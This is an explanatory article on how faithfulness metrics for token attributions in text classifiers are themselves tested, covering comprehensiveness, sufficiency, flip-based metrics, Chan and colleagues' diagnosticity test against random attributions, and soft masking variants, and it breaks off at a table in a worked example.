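# How faithfulness metrics for text classifier attributions are themselves evaluated

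## Token attributions and the metrics that score them

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, computes a score for each category, and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It predicts the category with the highest probability. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction just by inspecting those numbers.

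A token attribution is meant to explain a classifier's prediction after the fact by giving each token a score for how much it contributed. If a classifier labels "a dull film" negative, an attribution might give "dull" 0.8 and the other words scores close to zero. Papers also call these lists of scores interpretations, explanations or saliency scores. Different attribution methods often produce different lists for the same prediction. To choose among the methods, researchers use faithfulness metrics, which score how accurately an attribution reflects what the classifier relied on. These metrics also give conflicting results, so several research groups have begun to test the metrics themselves.

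### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

One family of methods uses gradients, or rates of change. A neural classifier represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding. Gradient saliency computes how fast the probability of the predicted class would change if that embedding moved slightly, and gives higher scores to tokens where it would change faster. This produces one number per dimension of the embedding, and these must be reduced to one number per token. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, do this in two ways, by averaging the numbers and by taking the length of the vector they form, and treat the results as separate methods. The length is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

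A gradient describes the model only very close to the input, where the output may already have levelled off. Integrated gradients addresses this by summing the gradients along a straight line from a neutral reference input to the actual one. DeepLift also uses a reference input. It compares each unit's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference, then passes the differences back layer by layer to assign each token a share of the difference in output.

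Other methods treat the classifier as a black box and vary its input. Occlusion, which the text literature often calls word omission, deletes one word, runs the model again and records the fall in probability. LIME creates many variants of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on all of them, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used between 500 and 5,000 variants per text. SHAP scores words using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A word's score is the average change in output when that word is added to a group of the other words, over all the orders in which the words could be added. The number of groups doubles with every extra word, so practical versions approximate the average.

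Many networks include attention, which computes a non-negative weight for each token's internal representation, with the weights adding up to one, and sums the weighted representations. Using these weights as importance scores is appealing partly because it takes almost no extra computation. However, each representation also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight at the position of "film" may have little to do with the word "film". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) starts from this problem.

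### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why conflicting attributions should not be judged by showing them to people. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

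They also rule out measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users. If a system highlighted random content words whenever its answer was right and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. They would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Human ratings fail because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

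Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) note in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that annotators in earlier rating studies agreed poorly with one another, and that their ratings mostly reflected what appealed to them. Nguyen asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output from a text with the top-scoring words highlighted, and found that their success correlated only moderately with automatic measures based on deleting words.

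A second approach compares attributions with passages that annotators have marked as the evidence for the correct label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared several methods in both ways in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets with such markings. On film reviews, attention matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match and random scores reach 0.259). But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more than deleting attention's, by 0.187 on average against 0.129. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on the metric. The deletion result cannot establish that LIME is more faithful, because it relies on one of the faithfulness metrics in dispute.

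In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption behind the human markings, that a model which answers correctly does so for the reasons a person would. They trained a model on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and four candidate answers. The model answered 65.7% of the development set correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the same model kept its original choice on 64.0% of samples (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

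An annotator would certainly mark the question as evidence, because no person could choose an answer sensibly without it. A faithful attribution for this model might give the question scores near zero, and a comparison with human markings would then penalize the attribution for being correct. The model's ability to answer without the question does not prove that it ignored the question when it was there, since other cues may have been enough on their own. But the experiment only needs to show that the model's reasons can differ from a reader's on a large share of items, including items the model gets right.

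### Six metrics that work by removing words

With human judgement ruled out, most researchers test attributions by intervening on the input. If an attribution correctly identifies the words a prediction depends on, removing those words should change the prediction, and removing others should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test relies on what they call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They report that the field uses this assumption but do not endorse it.

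Chan and colleagues compared the six most common metrics of this kind by how much computation each one needs and by how reliably it ranks a more faithful attribution above a less faithful one, which they call diagnosticity. In the formulas below, p(x) is the probability that the model, given text x, assigns to the class it predicted for the original text. "Top" means scored highest by the attribution being tested.

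DeYoung and colleagues proposed the first two, building on earlier work on rationales, the snippets of text that support a decision. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top words go:

Comprehensiveness = average over q of [ p(x) − p(x without its top q% of tokens) ]

Here q takes the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A high score means the model's confidence fell without those words, so higher is better. A negative score means its confidence rose, which is odd if those words were the reason for its prediction.

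Sufficiency reverses the operation and keeps only the top words:

Sufficiency = average over q of [ p(x) − p(only the top q% of tokens of x) ]

Lower sufficiency scores are better, because a small gap between the predicted class's probability on the full text and on the extract means that the selected words are enough to support the prediction. The score is negative when that probability is higher on the extract than on the full text. LIME, for example, scored −0.079 on one of the ERASER datasets.

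Averaging over several amounts of removal comes from image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked regions of an image by importance, overwrote them one after another with random pixels, and tracked the classifier's score. They called their summary the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × the sum, for k from 0 to L, of [ f(x) − f(x after k removals) ]

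In this formula, f is the classifier's score, L is the number of removal steps, and the result is averaged over all images. A ranking that puts the most sensitive regions first makes the score fall steeply at the start, so the area over the curve is larger. Nguyen applied the measure to text, deleting up to ten words.

Metric definitions vary between papers, which matters when comparing their figures. DeYoung and colleagues sum over five removal levels but divide by six, following Samek and colleagues, while Chan and colleagues divide by five. For comprehensiveness, the first number is therefore five-sixths of the second. For sufficiency, the ERASER formula taken literally also includes a term for keeping no words. That term is the same for every attribution of a given text, so it changes the scores but not the ranking. Ju and colleagues use "AOPC" for the drop at a single removal level,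 without averaging. The ERASER paper also has a version with one cut-off, set to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked.

Atanasova and colleagues describe their measure as a sufficiency estimate, but it masks the top-ranked words in steps from 0 to 100% and records the loss in the model's performance, which is much closer to what ERASER calls comprehensiveness. Papers also differ in how they remove words, with some deleting them and others substituting a mask or padding symbol. Critics object that the resulting text may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

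The next pair of metrics ignores probabilities and records only whether the predicted class changes, an event known as a decision flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras named and defined the simpler one:

Single-token flip = 1 if removing the top token changes the predicted class, otherwise 0

The average over a test set is the percentage of predictions that a single deletion changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras found averages between 5.4% and 11.7% with ordinary attention-based scores, and no higher than 14% with their improved versions. For most texts, then, the metric gives every attribution a score of zero.

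The other flip metric continues removing words until something happens:

Flip fraction = k / n

In this formula, n is the number of tokens and k is the smallest number of top tokens whose removal changes the predicted class. If the class never changes, the score is 1. Lower scores are considered better because a good ranking should put the words that drive the decision near the top. Chan and colleagues credit the metric to Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). However, Serrano and Smith zeroed attention weights inside the network, from the highest ranked down, and rescaled the rest, without removing any words. Nguyen had already deleted words in order of importance until the class changed, and called this the "switching point". Nguyen notes that this method has the advantage of working with classifiers that output only a class, without probabilities.

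The last two metrics use the size of the scores as well as their order. Chan and colleagues took both from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360. Arya and colleagues say that neither metric was new. Both metrics use Pearson's correlation coefficient ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line.

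Correlation = −ρ( scores, probabilities after removing each token on its own )

Each token is put back into the text before the next one is removed. Removing an important token should leave a low probability, so a good attribution produces a negative ρ, which the minus sign turns into a high score.

Monotonicity = ρ( scores, probabilities as tokens accumulate )

Monotonicity pairs the attribution scores, in descending order, with the model's probabilities for the full text, the text without its top token, the text without its top two, and so on until one token is left. In reverse order, the text grows from its least important token to its most important, and the probability should rise as it does. Arya and colleagues only checked whether the probability rose at each step. Chan and colleagues instead calculated a correlation between the scores and the probabilities.

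### A worked example

This invented example illustrates the disagreement. A sentiment classifier gives the four-word review "great superb film overall" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table shows its probabilities for "positive" on the shorter texts.

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb film overall | 0.94 |
| great film overall | 0.93 |
| great superb overall | 0.80 |
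| great superb film | 0.94 |
| film overall | 0.40 |
| great overall | 0.75 |
| great superb | 0.79 |
| superb film | 0.92 |
| great | 0.72 |
| film | 0.41 |
| overall | 0.42 |

Attribution A scores the words 4, 3, 2 and 1 in sentence order, so "great" ranks first and "superb" second. Attribution B uses word omission, so each word's score is the drop from removing only that word. The scores are 0.01 for "great", 0.02 for "superb", 0.15 for "film" and 0.01 for "overall". B therefore ranks "film" first and "superb" second, with the other two tied.

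The text is so short that one word and two words can stand in for the percentage levels. Under A, removing "great" lowers the predicted probability by 0.01 and removing "great superb" lowers it by 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.28. Under B, removing "film" lowers it by 0.15 and removing "film" and "superb" lowers it by 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.175. For sufficiency, keeping only A's top word leaves a gap of 0.23 and keeping its top two leaves 0.16, for an average of 0.195. B's gaps are 0.54 and 0.03, for an average of 0.285. Removing words in A's order flips the decision after two of the four words. Removing them in B's order flips it after three, if "great" goes before "overall" to break the tie.

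| Metric | Better score | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.28 | 0.175 | A |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.195 | 0.285 | A |
| Flip fraction | lower | 0.50 | 0.75 | A |
| Single-token flip | 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Correlation | higher | about −0.25 | 1 | B |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.89 | 0.69 or 0.96 | depends on the tie |

Of the first five metrics, three rank A higher, one ranks B higher, and one does not distinguish them. Monotonicity ranks A higher if "great" is removed before "overall" and B higher if "overall" is removed first, although B gives the two words the same score.

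This happens because "great" and "superb" are redundant. Removing either one barely affects the model's output, but removing both changes its prediction. Word omission removes only one word at a time, so it gives each of them almost no credit. B's perfect correlation score is also less impressive than it looks, because the metric compares an attribution with the effects of single-word removals, and B consists of exactly those effects. B does correctly identify "film" as the word whose removal alone hurts the prediction most, but A is a better guide to which words the model cannot lose together. When words overlap in this way, the linearity assumption fails, and there is no longer a single answer to how much each word contributed.

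Such overlap is common in real texts. When Serrano and Smith zeroed the highest attention weight in their classifiers, the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. They suggest this is partly because the relevant signal is spread over a document. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough. Chan and colleagues give a real case of contradictory rankings, in which they used two metrics to rank four attribution methods on a small network trained on film reviews. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", the flip fraction ranked LIME first and word omission last, while sufficiency reversed those two positions.

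Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree in the invented example, but they can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model for which the two metrics rank a pair of attributions in opposite orders. With the model's output rescaled so that the full input scores 1, an attribution that selects features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75. One that selects features 3 and 4 has 0.70 and 0.95, which is worse on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness. The model is an ordinary one in that adding a feature never lowers its score. A third attribution, which like B scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed, comes last on both metrics. Yet it is perfect on infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the change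 in output, here when one feature at a time is removed.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, such as which comparisons count and what an attribution is supposed to mean, and that each metric settles them differently. If so, a test can show how reliably a metric measures something without showing that it measures the right thing. Chan and colleagues start from a more modest requirement, which a metric should meet under any definition of faithfulness. It should at least distinguish between an attribution computed from the model and one made of random numbers.

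## Tests against random attributions

In the "cop story" example from Chan and colleagues, flip fraction ranked LIME first and sufficiency ranked word omission first. The two metrics agreed only in ranking integrated gradients second and gradient saliency third. Deciding whether LIME or word omission explains this prediction better therefore requires choosing which metric to trust, and Chan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested how well the metrics measure faithfulness.

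### Diagnosticity and its error bound

Chan and colleagues define diagnosticity as a probability. If u and v are attributions of the same prediction and F is a metric, then:

D(F) = P( F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

A metric that always ranked such pairs correctly would have a diagnosticity of 100%. One that tossed a coin would have 50%.

To estimate this probability, researchers need a collection of pairs in which they know that u is the more faithful attribution. They cannot know this without a trustworthy way to measure faithfulness, which is the thing they are looking for. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, and they get round it by asking for less. They accept pairs in which u is merely very likely to be more faithful, and write ε (epsilon) for the chance of error they allow:

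D_ε(F) = P( F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε )

They then prove that this relaxed quantity differs from true diagnosticity by less than ε. Take a pair in which u is the more faithful attribution with probability 1 − ε. In that case, F ranks u higher with probability D. In the remaining case, which has probability ε, F still ranks u higher with some other probability, W. Together this gives:

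D_ε = D × (1 − ε) + W × ε = D + ε × (W − D)

W and D both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the error is at most ε. If ε is 0.05 and a metric's measured diagnosticity is 75%, its true diagnosticity is between 70% and 80%.

Chan and colleagues call a set of pairs an "ε-faithfulness golden set" if the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution and all meet the relaxed condition. The estimate from such a set is the share of pairs in which F gives u the strictly better score.

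D is supposed to be the success rate on all pairs in which one attribution is more faithful than the other, including pairs of good attributions that differ slightly. The proof instead uses the success rate on the kind of pairs in the golden set and treats the two rates as equal. Because of this gap, the bound does not guard against a golden set of unusually easy pairs.

### How Chan and colleagues built the pairs

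For the unfaithful side, Chan and colleagues chose random numbers. An attribution that has nothing to do with the model's decision process is unfaithful by definition, and random scores have nothing to do with it. For the faithful side they used established attribution methods, which either query the model or differentiate it. They argue that the result is "highly likely" to be more faithful than noise, and therefore that ε should be small. The procedure runs as follows:

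1. Draw a text at random from a dataset's test set, with the classifier's prediction for it.
2. Draw one of six method variants at random: LIME, word omission, and the averaged and vector-length forms of gradient saliency and integrated gradients.
3. Use that variant to compute the attribution u.
4. Create the attribution v by giving each token a random score, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
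5. Add the pair to the golden set, and repeat until the set holds 8,000 pairs.

They did this for three datasets and two classifiers, which makes six golden sets and 48,000 pairs. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and AG News contains news items in four topic classes. One classifier was BERT, a pretrained network that represents each word in the context of all the others. The other was a single-layer convolutional network (CNN) that processes three neighbouring words at a time. BERT was more accurate as measured by macro-F1, which weights all classes equally and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.917, 0.918 and 0.946 on the three datasets, against 0.804, 0.864 and 0.919 for the CNN.

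### The results

The table gives the diagnosticity that Chan and colleagues found for each metric, in per cent.

| Metric | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDB | BERT, AG News | BERT average | CNN, SST | CNN, IMDB | CNN, AG News | CNN average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.38 | 80.44 | 74.23 | 76.69 | 71.39 | 73.46 | 81.73 | 75.53 |
| Sufficiency | 71.03 | 79.33 | 70.42 | 73.60 | 71.54 | 75.91 | 77.97 | 75.14 |
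| Monotonicity | 75.87 | 75.82 | 68.33 | 73.34 | 72.39 | 77.09 | 75.12 | 74.87 |
| Flip fraction | 65.16 | 72.02 | 65.68 | 67.62 | 63.76 | 70.74 | 57.61 | 64.04 |
| Correlation | 65.46 | 68.06 | 67.23 | 66.91 | 72.17 | 68.92 | 71.82 | 70.97 |
| Single-token flip | 14.79 | 6.07 | 3.34 | 8.07 | 17.29 | 9.27 | 4.84 | 10.47 |

Comprehensiveness has the highest average for both classifiers and sufficiency the second highest, and Chan and colleagues conclude that these two metrics are the most effective. However, monotonicity scores highest in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset (BERT on SST, and the CNN on SST and IMDB). Comprehensiveness scores highest in the other three, and sufficiency in none. For the CNN on SST, comprehensiveness is only fourth. With BERT, the correlation metric has a slightly lower average than flip fraction, although Chan and colleagues write that the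 two flip metrics have the lowest averages.

One proposed explanation for why comprehensiveness does better than sufficiency with BERT is that BERT's representation of each word depends on all the others, so removing the important words disturbs the whole context and probably changes the output greatly. This explains why comprehensiveness scores would be large, but not quite why they would be larger for a real attribution than for a random one, since removing random words disturbs the context too.

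Some of the gaps in the table are too small to mean anything. Sufficiency leads monotonicity by an average of 0.26 percentage points with BERT and 0.27 with the CNN. A metric that ranks about 75% of 8,000 pairs correctly has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8,000), or about 0.5 points, which falls to about 0.3 when averaged over three datasets. Both metrics were tested on the same pairs, so part of their error cancels in the comparison. But if they ranked one pair in five differently, the standard error of the difference between their averages would still be about 0.3 points. The data therefore do not show which of the two is better overall.

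Which metric scores higher depends on the dataset. With BERT, monotonicity leads sufficiency by 4.8 points on SST, while sufficiency leads by 3.5 points on IMDB and 2.1 on AG News. These differences are several times the sampling error, and the two metrics' averages are close only because the differences mostly cancel out. For generalizing to new sentences, the sampling error on SST is somewhat larger than the formula suggests, because the test set has 1,821 sentences and 8,000 draws use each one more than four times on average.

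### Ties and the single-token flip

Single-token flip has by far the worst score, 8%, where a coin toss would reach 50%, because most pairs are ties and the estimate counts a tie as a failure. A pair is a success only if u scores strictly higher than v, which happens only when deleting u's top word changes the predicted class and deleting v's top word does not. A single deletion seldom changes the class, so both attributions score 0 in the great majority of pairs.

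Suppose deleting the method's top word flips the decision in 10% of texts and deleting a random word flips it in 2%, independently of each other. The metric then ranks the method higher in 9.8% of pairs and the random scores higher in 1.8%, and the other 88.4% are ties. The metric is right in 84% of the pairs that aren't ties, but Chan and colleagues' count would give it 9.8%.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) changes the calculation of diagnosticity to count a tie as half a success. A metric that assigns random scores then has an expected diagnosticity of 0.5, as does one that gives every attribution the same score. Under the original rule, the constant metric would have a diagnosticity of 0.

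The new rule, which gives half credit for ties, could raise single-token flip's score to at most 54.0% with BERT, where it succeeds outright on 8.07% of pairs and at best ties on the rest. The same calculation gives at most 55.2% for the CNN. Both figures are below the strict scores of the other five metrics, so single-token flip stays in last place. Under the new rule, it no longer looks perverse, but it is nearly uninformative about a single text.

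Flip fraction has a milder version of the problem. If a classifier predicts the same class for an empty text as for the original, removing words may never change its decision, and both attributions then score 1. Chan and colleagues mention this bias towards certain classes as a reason for the metric's weak results. Giving half credit for ties would raise flip fraction's own score by an unknown amount, so it is uncertain how it ranks against the correlation metric.

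Metrics that record only flips can also do badly on explanations that language models write in words. Zaman and Srivastava studied metrics that corrupt the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They scored each metric in a yes-or-no form, which records a flip, and a continuous form, which records the drop in the answer's score, and gave half credit for ties in both. On a fact-checking task, the metric that replaces the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.500 in its yes-or-no form and 0.828 in its continuous form. For a metric that paraphrases the reasoning, however, the yes-or-no form did better on three of the four tasks, though some of the differences were small.

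### Random scores are an easy opponent

A metric that cannot distinguish an attribution from noise is of little use, but passing the test is weaker evidence, because a metric can pass without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric could ignore the classifier and count how many of the top-ranked words appear in a dictionary of emotional words. On film reviews, LIME's top words would include "dull" and "superb" far more often than a random selection would, so this metric would probably score well above 50%. It would be measuring plausibility, which faithfulness metrics are meant to avoid.

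Researchers also usually need to choose between two real methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, or LIME and word omission in the "cop story" sentence, but the golden set never pairs two real methods. For the CNN, sufficiency has a diagnosticity of 75.14% and flip fraction 64.04%. These percentages measure how often each metric separates a method from noise, not whether it separates two methods correctly, so sufficiency's higher score doesn't show that word omission is the better choice for that sentence.

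Later work has tended to adopt the narrower meaning. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) describes diagnosticity as a metric's ability to separate random explanations from non-random ones. This accurately describes what the procedure estimates, but it is much narrower than the original definition.

Zaman and Srivastava tested metrics against a harder alternative than random attributions, although for written explanations rather than token attributions. They edited a language model's knowledge in two different ways that led to the same answer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, a copy edited to treat her as a researcher answers "no", and so does a copy edited to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, yet equally fluent and relevant for both. Metrics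 often scored close to chance on these pairs. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the best metric reached 0.682 and 0.585 on the two models they tested, while a metric that cuts the reasoning short scored 0.468 and 0.435, which is worse than guessing. These are different metrics from the six that Chan and colleagues tested, so the drop can't be assumed to apply to those six, but the results show that metrics can perform poorly when the unfaithful explanation is a sensible one.

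Chan and colleagues say that people mainly use faithfulness metrics to compare methods by their average score on a dataset and to spot individual unfaithful attributions. Diagnosticity bears directly on the second use, since it measures success on single texts. For the first, many of the errors it counts may not matter. If a metric ranks the better of two methods higher on 70% of texts and its mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly favour the better method on a majority of 100 texts. But a systematic bias in favour of one method does not average out over any number of texts, and a test against random attributions is unlikely to detect it.

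### How often the random attribution might be better

The estimate depends on ε being small. Chan and colleagues argue that it should be, because real methods draw on the model's behaviour and random numbers do not, but they did not measure ε. Several other studies have included random attributions as a baseline, with mixed results for real methods.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, masked the 10% of words that an attribution ranked highest and had a second language model fill the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's decision. If the decision held, they masked another 10%, and so on up to 50%. The better the attribution, the fewer words they should have to mask. The classifier was a fine-tuned Gemma-2b language model. On 200 sentences from SST-2, a two-class version of SST, with one of the three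 gap-filling models, they had to mask an average of 33.4% of words for gradient saliency reduced to vector length, 35.5% for a method much like word omission, 44.1% for KernelSHAP, 44.6% for random scores and 45.7% for integrated gradients. KernelSHAP approximates SHAP by fitting a linear model to altered texts, much as LIME does. On AG News, the figures for all the methods were between 42.0% and 44.0%, not much better than the 44.0% for random scores.

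Some of the differences between studies may come from implementation details. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients in only five steps, while *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) used 50. Its test masks words in order of importance, retrains the classifier on the masked texts, and compares its performance with that of a classifier retrained after random masking. A score of 0 means that the attribution was no better than random, and 100 is the theoretical maximum. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, all the gradient-based methods beat random masking on SST and IMDB, scoring between 16.9 and 35.1. With a recurrent network, plain gradients scored 3.1 on IMDB, statistically indistinguishable from 0. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −13.9 with a recurrent network and 56.7 with RoBERTa.

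The result also depends on how a method turns its numbers into one score per token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained RoBERTa to cope with masked words and then repeated the comparison with random masking, without retraining at each step. On SST-2, the gradient multiplied by the input scored −12.2 when they kept its sign and 23.5 when they used its absolute value. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, also found that the method used to reduce a gradient vector to a single number can make a large difference, and that integrated gradients can give very poor results on text.

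The second finding casts particular doubt on one of the six variants in the golden set, which averages a gradient over the dimensions of an embedding and keeps the signs. This average gives the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same tiny amount. That change doesn't correspond to anything about a word, so there is no obvious reason for the average to reflect the word's importance.

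None of these studies measures ε, because they report averages over a dataset and ε concerns individual pairs. They also rely on faithfulness metrics, so their results could reflect a failure of the metrics rather than of integrated gradients. But rejecting the results for that reason would leave no evidence for or against the golden set, while accepting them means accepting that random scores sometimes match a real method. To illustrate the possible size of ε, suppose two of the six variants were no better than random numbers, and so were the more faithful attribution in only half their pairs, while the other four were always more faithful. A sixth of the golden set would then be in the wrong order, giving an ε of about 0.17.

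### What a score of 74% could mean

With an ε of that size, a diagnosticity score has more than one reading. Let ε now stand for the actual share of pairs in which the random attribution is the more faithful one, and suppose that the metric's errors are symmetric, meaning that it picks the more faithful attribution equally often whichever side it is on. A metric that is right 90% of the time, tested with ε = 0.2, then gets this score:

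0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The first product covers pairs that are the right way round and that the metric ranks correctly. The second covers pairs that are the wrong way round and that the metric ranks incorrectly, which are counted as successes. A metric that is right 74% of the time also scores 74% when tested with ε = 0, so the score does not distinguish the two cases.

Solving for true diagnosticity gives D = (score − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of pairs in the golden set that are the wrong way round. The average score of 76.69% for comprehensiveness with BERT would correspond to a true value of about 83% if ε were 0.1 and about 94% if ε were 0.2. Symmetry also means that a score can be no higher than 1 − ε, so the 81.73% that comprehensiveness reached with the CNN on AG News would mean that no more than about 18% of the pairs in that golden set were the wrong way round.

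If the errors are symmetric, a higher score still means a higher diagnosticity, because all six metrics judged the same pairs and so share the same ε. The true gaps between the metrics would be wider than the measured ones. Comparisons between datasets or classifiers are less reliable, because ε could differ from one golden set to the next. Sufficiency's rise from 70.42% with BERT on AG News to 77.97% with the CNN might reflect a change in the metric's reliability or attribution methods that work better on a simpler network.

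Symmetry is a generous assumption, however, because some of the methods treated as faithful work the same way as the metrics. Word omission and LIME both remove words, as comprehensiveness does. If deleting a word garbles a sentence and the classifier reacts to the garbling, word omission gives that word a high score, and comprehensiveness rates the attribution highly for the same reason. The pair then counts as a success for the metric even if the random scores were closer to the classifier's real reasons.

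A metric biased toward the real method can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose the random attribution is more faithful in a fraction ε = 0.2 of pairs. A metric that ranks the real method higher in 70% of pairs, regardless of which attribution is more faithful, scores 70%. A metric that has symmetric errors and is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The correlation metric overlaps exactly with word omission if both delete words in the same way. Word omission then gets a correlation of 1 on every text, as attribution B did in the worked example above, and always beats random scores. Because word omission supplies one pair in six, this guarantees about 16.7 points of the metric's score. On the other five variants, the metric's average success rate would be about 60% with BERT, compared with 66.91% overall, and about 65% with the CNN, compared with 70.97% overall.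 Similar corrections are not possible for the other metrics, where the overlap is only partial, because Chan and colleagues report one pooled figure for each golden set.

The results of Madsen, Reddy and Chandar support the same conclusion. When their metric masked words, the methods that also mask words scored highest. On SST-2, signed word omission scored 171.3 and signed integrated gradients 105.6 (scores can exceed 100 because a signed attribution can push the classifier towards the opposite class). They expected this because they had trained the classifier to handle masking, and they regard the methods as more faithful for that reason. If a classifier's reliance on a word is just its response to losing that word, they are right, and the overlap is not a flaw in the golden set either. If there is more to faithfulness than that, including word omission in the golden set partly assumes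 which methods are faithful.

For future work, Chan and colleagues suggest replacing the presumed-faithful attributions with known ones. In a white-box model such as linear regression, researchers can read each word's contribution from the model's weights and treat it as the ground truth. No random attribution could be more faithful, so ε would be 0. Researchers could also make the unfaithful attributions harder to tell from the true one by altering the true one slightly instead of replacing it with noise. The drawback is that a linear model adds up the contributions of its words, so the linearity assumption holds by construction. Redundant words like "great" and "superb" in the worked example, where either one alone is enough, could not arise, so a metric that mishandles them could still get a perfect score.

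## The same test with partial removal

Researchers can apply Chan and colleagues' test to any new metric. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras used it to argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency should remove part of every word instead of a few whole words.

Zhao and Aletras mainly object that the usual versions, which they call "hard" metrics, ignore most of what an attribution contains. Suppose two attributions of "I like this movie" both rank "like" first and "movie" second, but one scores the two words 0.9 and 0.5 and the other 0.6 and 0.5. A hard metric uses the scores only to choose which words to remove, so both attributions get the same result at every cut-off. Averaging over several cut-offs picks up differences in the order of the words, but not in the size of their scores. They also expected partial removal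 to keep the input closer to the training data.

### Normalised scores

The new metrics start from a rescaled form of the old ones, taken from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020). The rescaling deals with models that favour one class even when given no text. One classifier in the paper, trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" for an empty text. Annotators had highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty selection got a sufficiency of 0.971, where 1 is the best possible score.

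Carton and colleagues therefore compare every change with the null difference, N, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the model gets no text at all:

N = max(0, p(x) − p(empty text))

If R stands for the attribution's top words, their two metrics simplify to:

Normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R)) / N

Normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R only)) / N

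Higher scores are now better for both. The "max(0, …)" turns a negative drop into zero, so an attribution gets the same score whether removing its words leaves the model's confidence unchanged or raises it. DeYoung and colleagues did not clip their scores. Carton and colleagues report similar trends with and without clipping, but they looked at average scores, and clipping can matter more when comparing two attributions on a single text.

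### Masking part of each embedding

Zhao and Aletras kept these formulas and changed the way words disappear. For each number in a token's embedding, they draw a random 1 or 0 and multiply the number by it. The probability of drawing a 1 depends on the token's attribution score a, which must lie between 0 and 1:

Soft sufficiency: probability of keeping each number = a

Soft comprehensiveness: probability of keeping each number = 1 − a

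BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of them under soft sufficiency and about 77 under soft comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and weakening the model's attention to each token, but masking numbers in the embeddings worked better.

In an invented example, the two attributions of "I like this movie" both score "I" and "this" at 0.1. A classifier gives the full text a 0.90 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50, so N is 0.40.

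| What the classifier receives | Probability under A (0.9, 0.5) | Probability under B (0.6, 0.5) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
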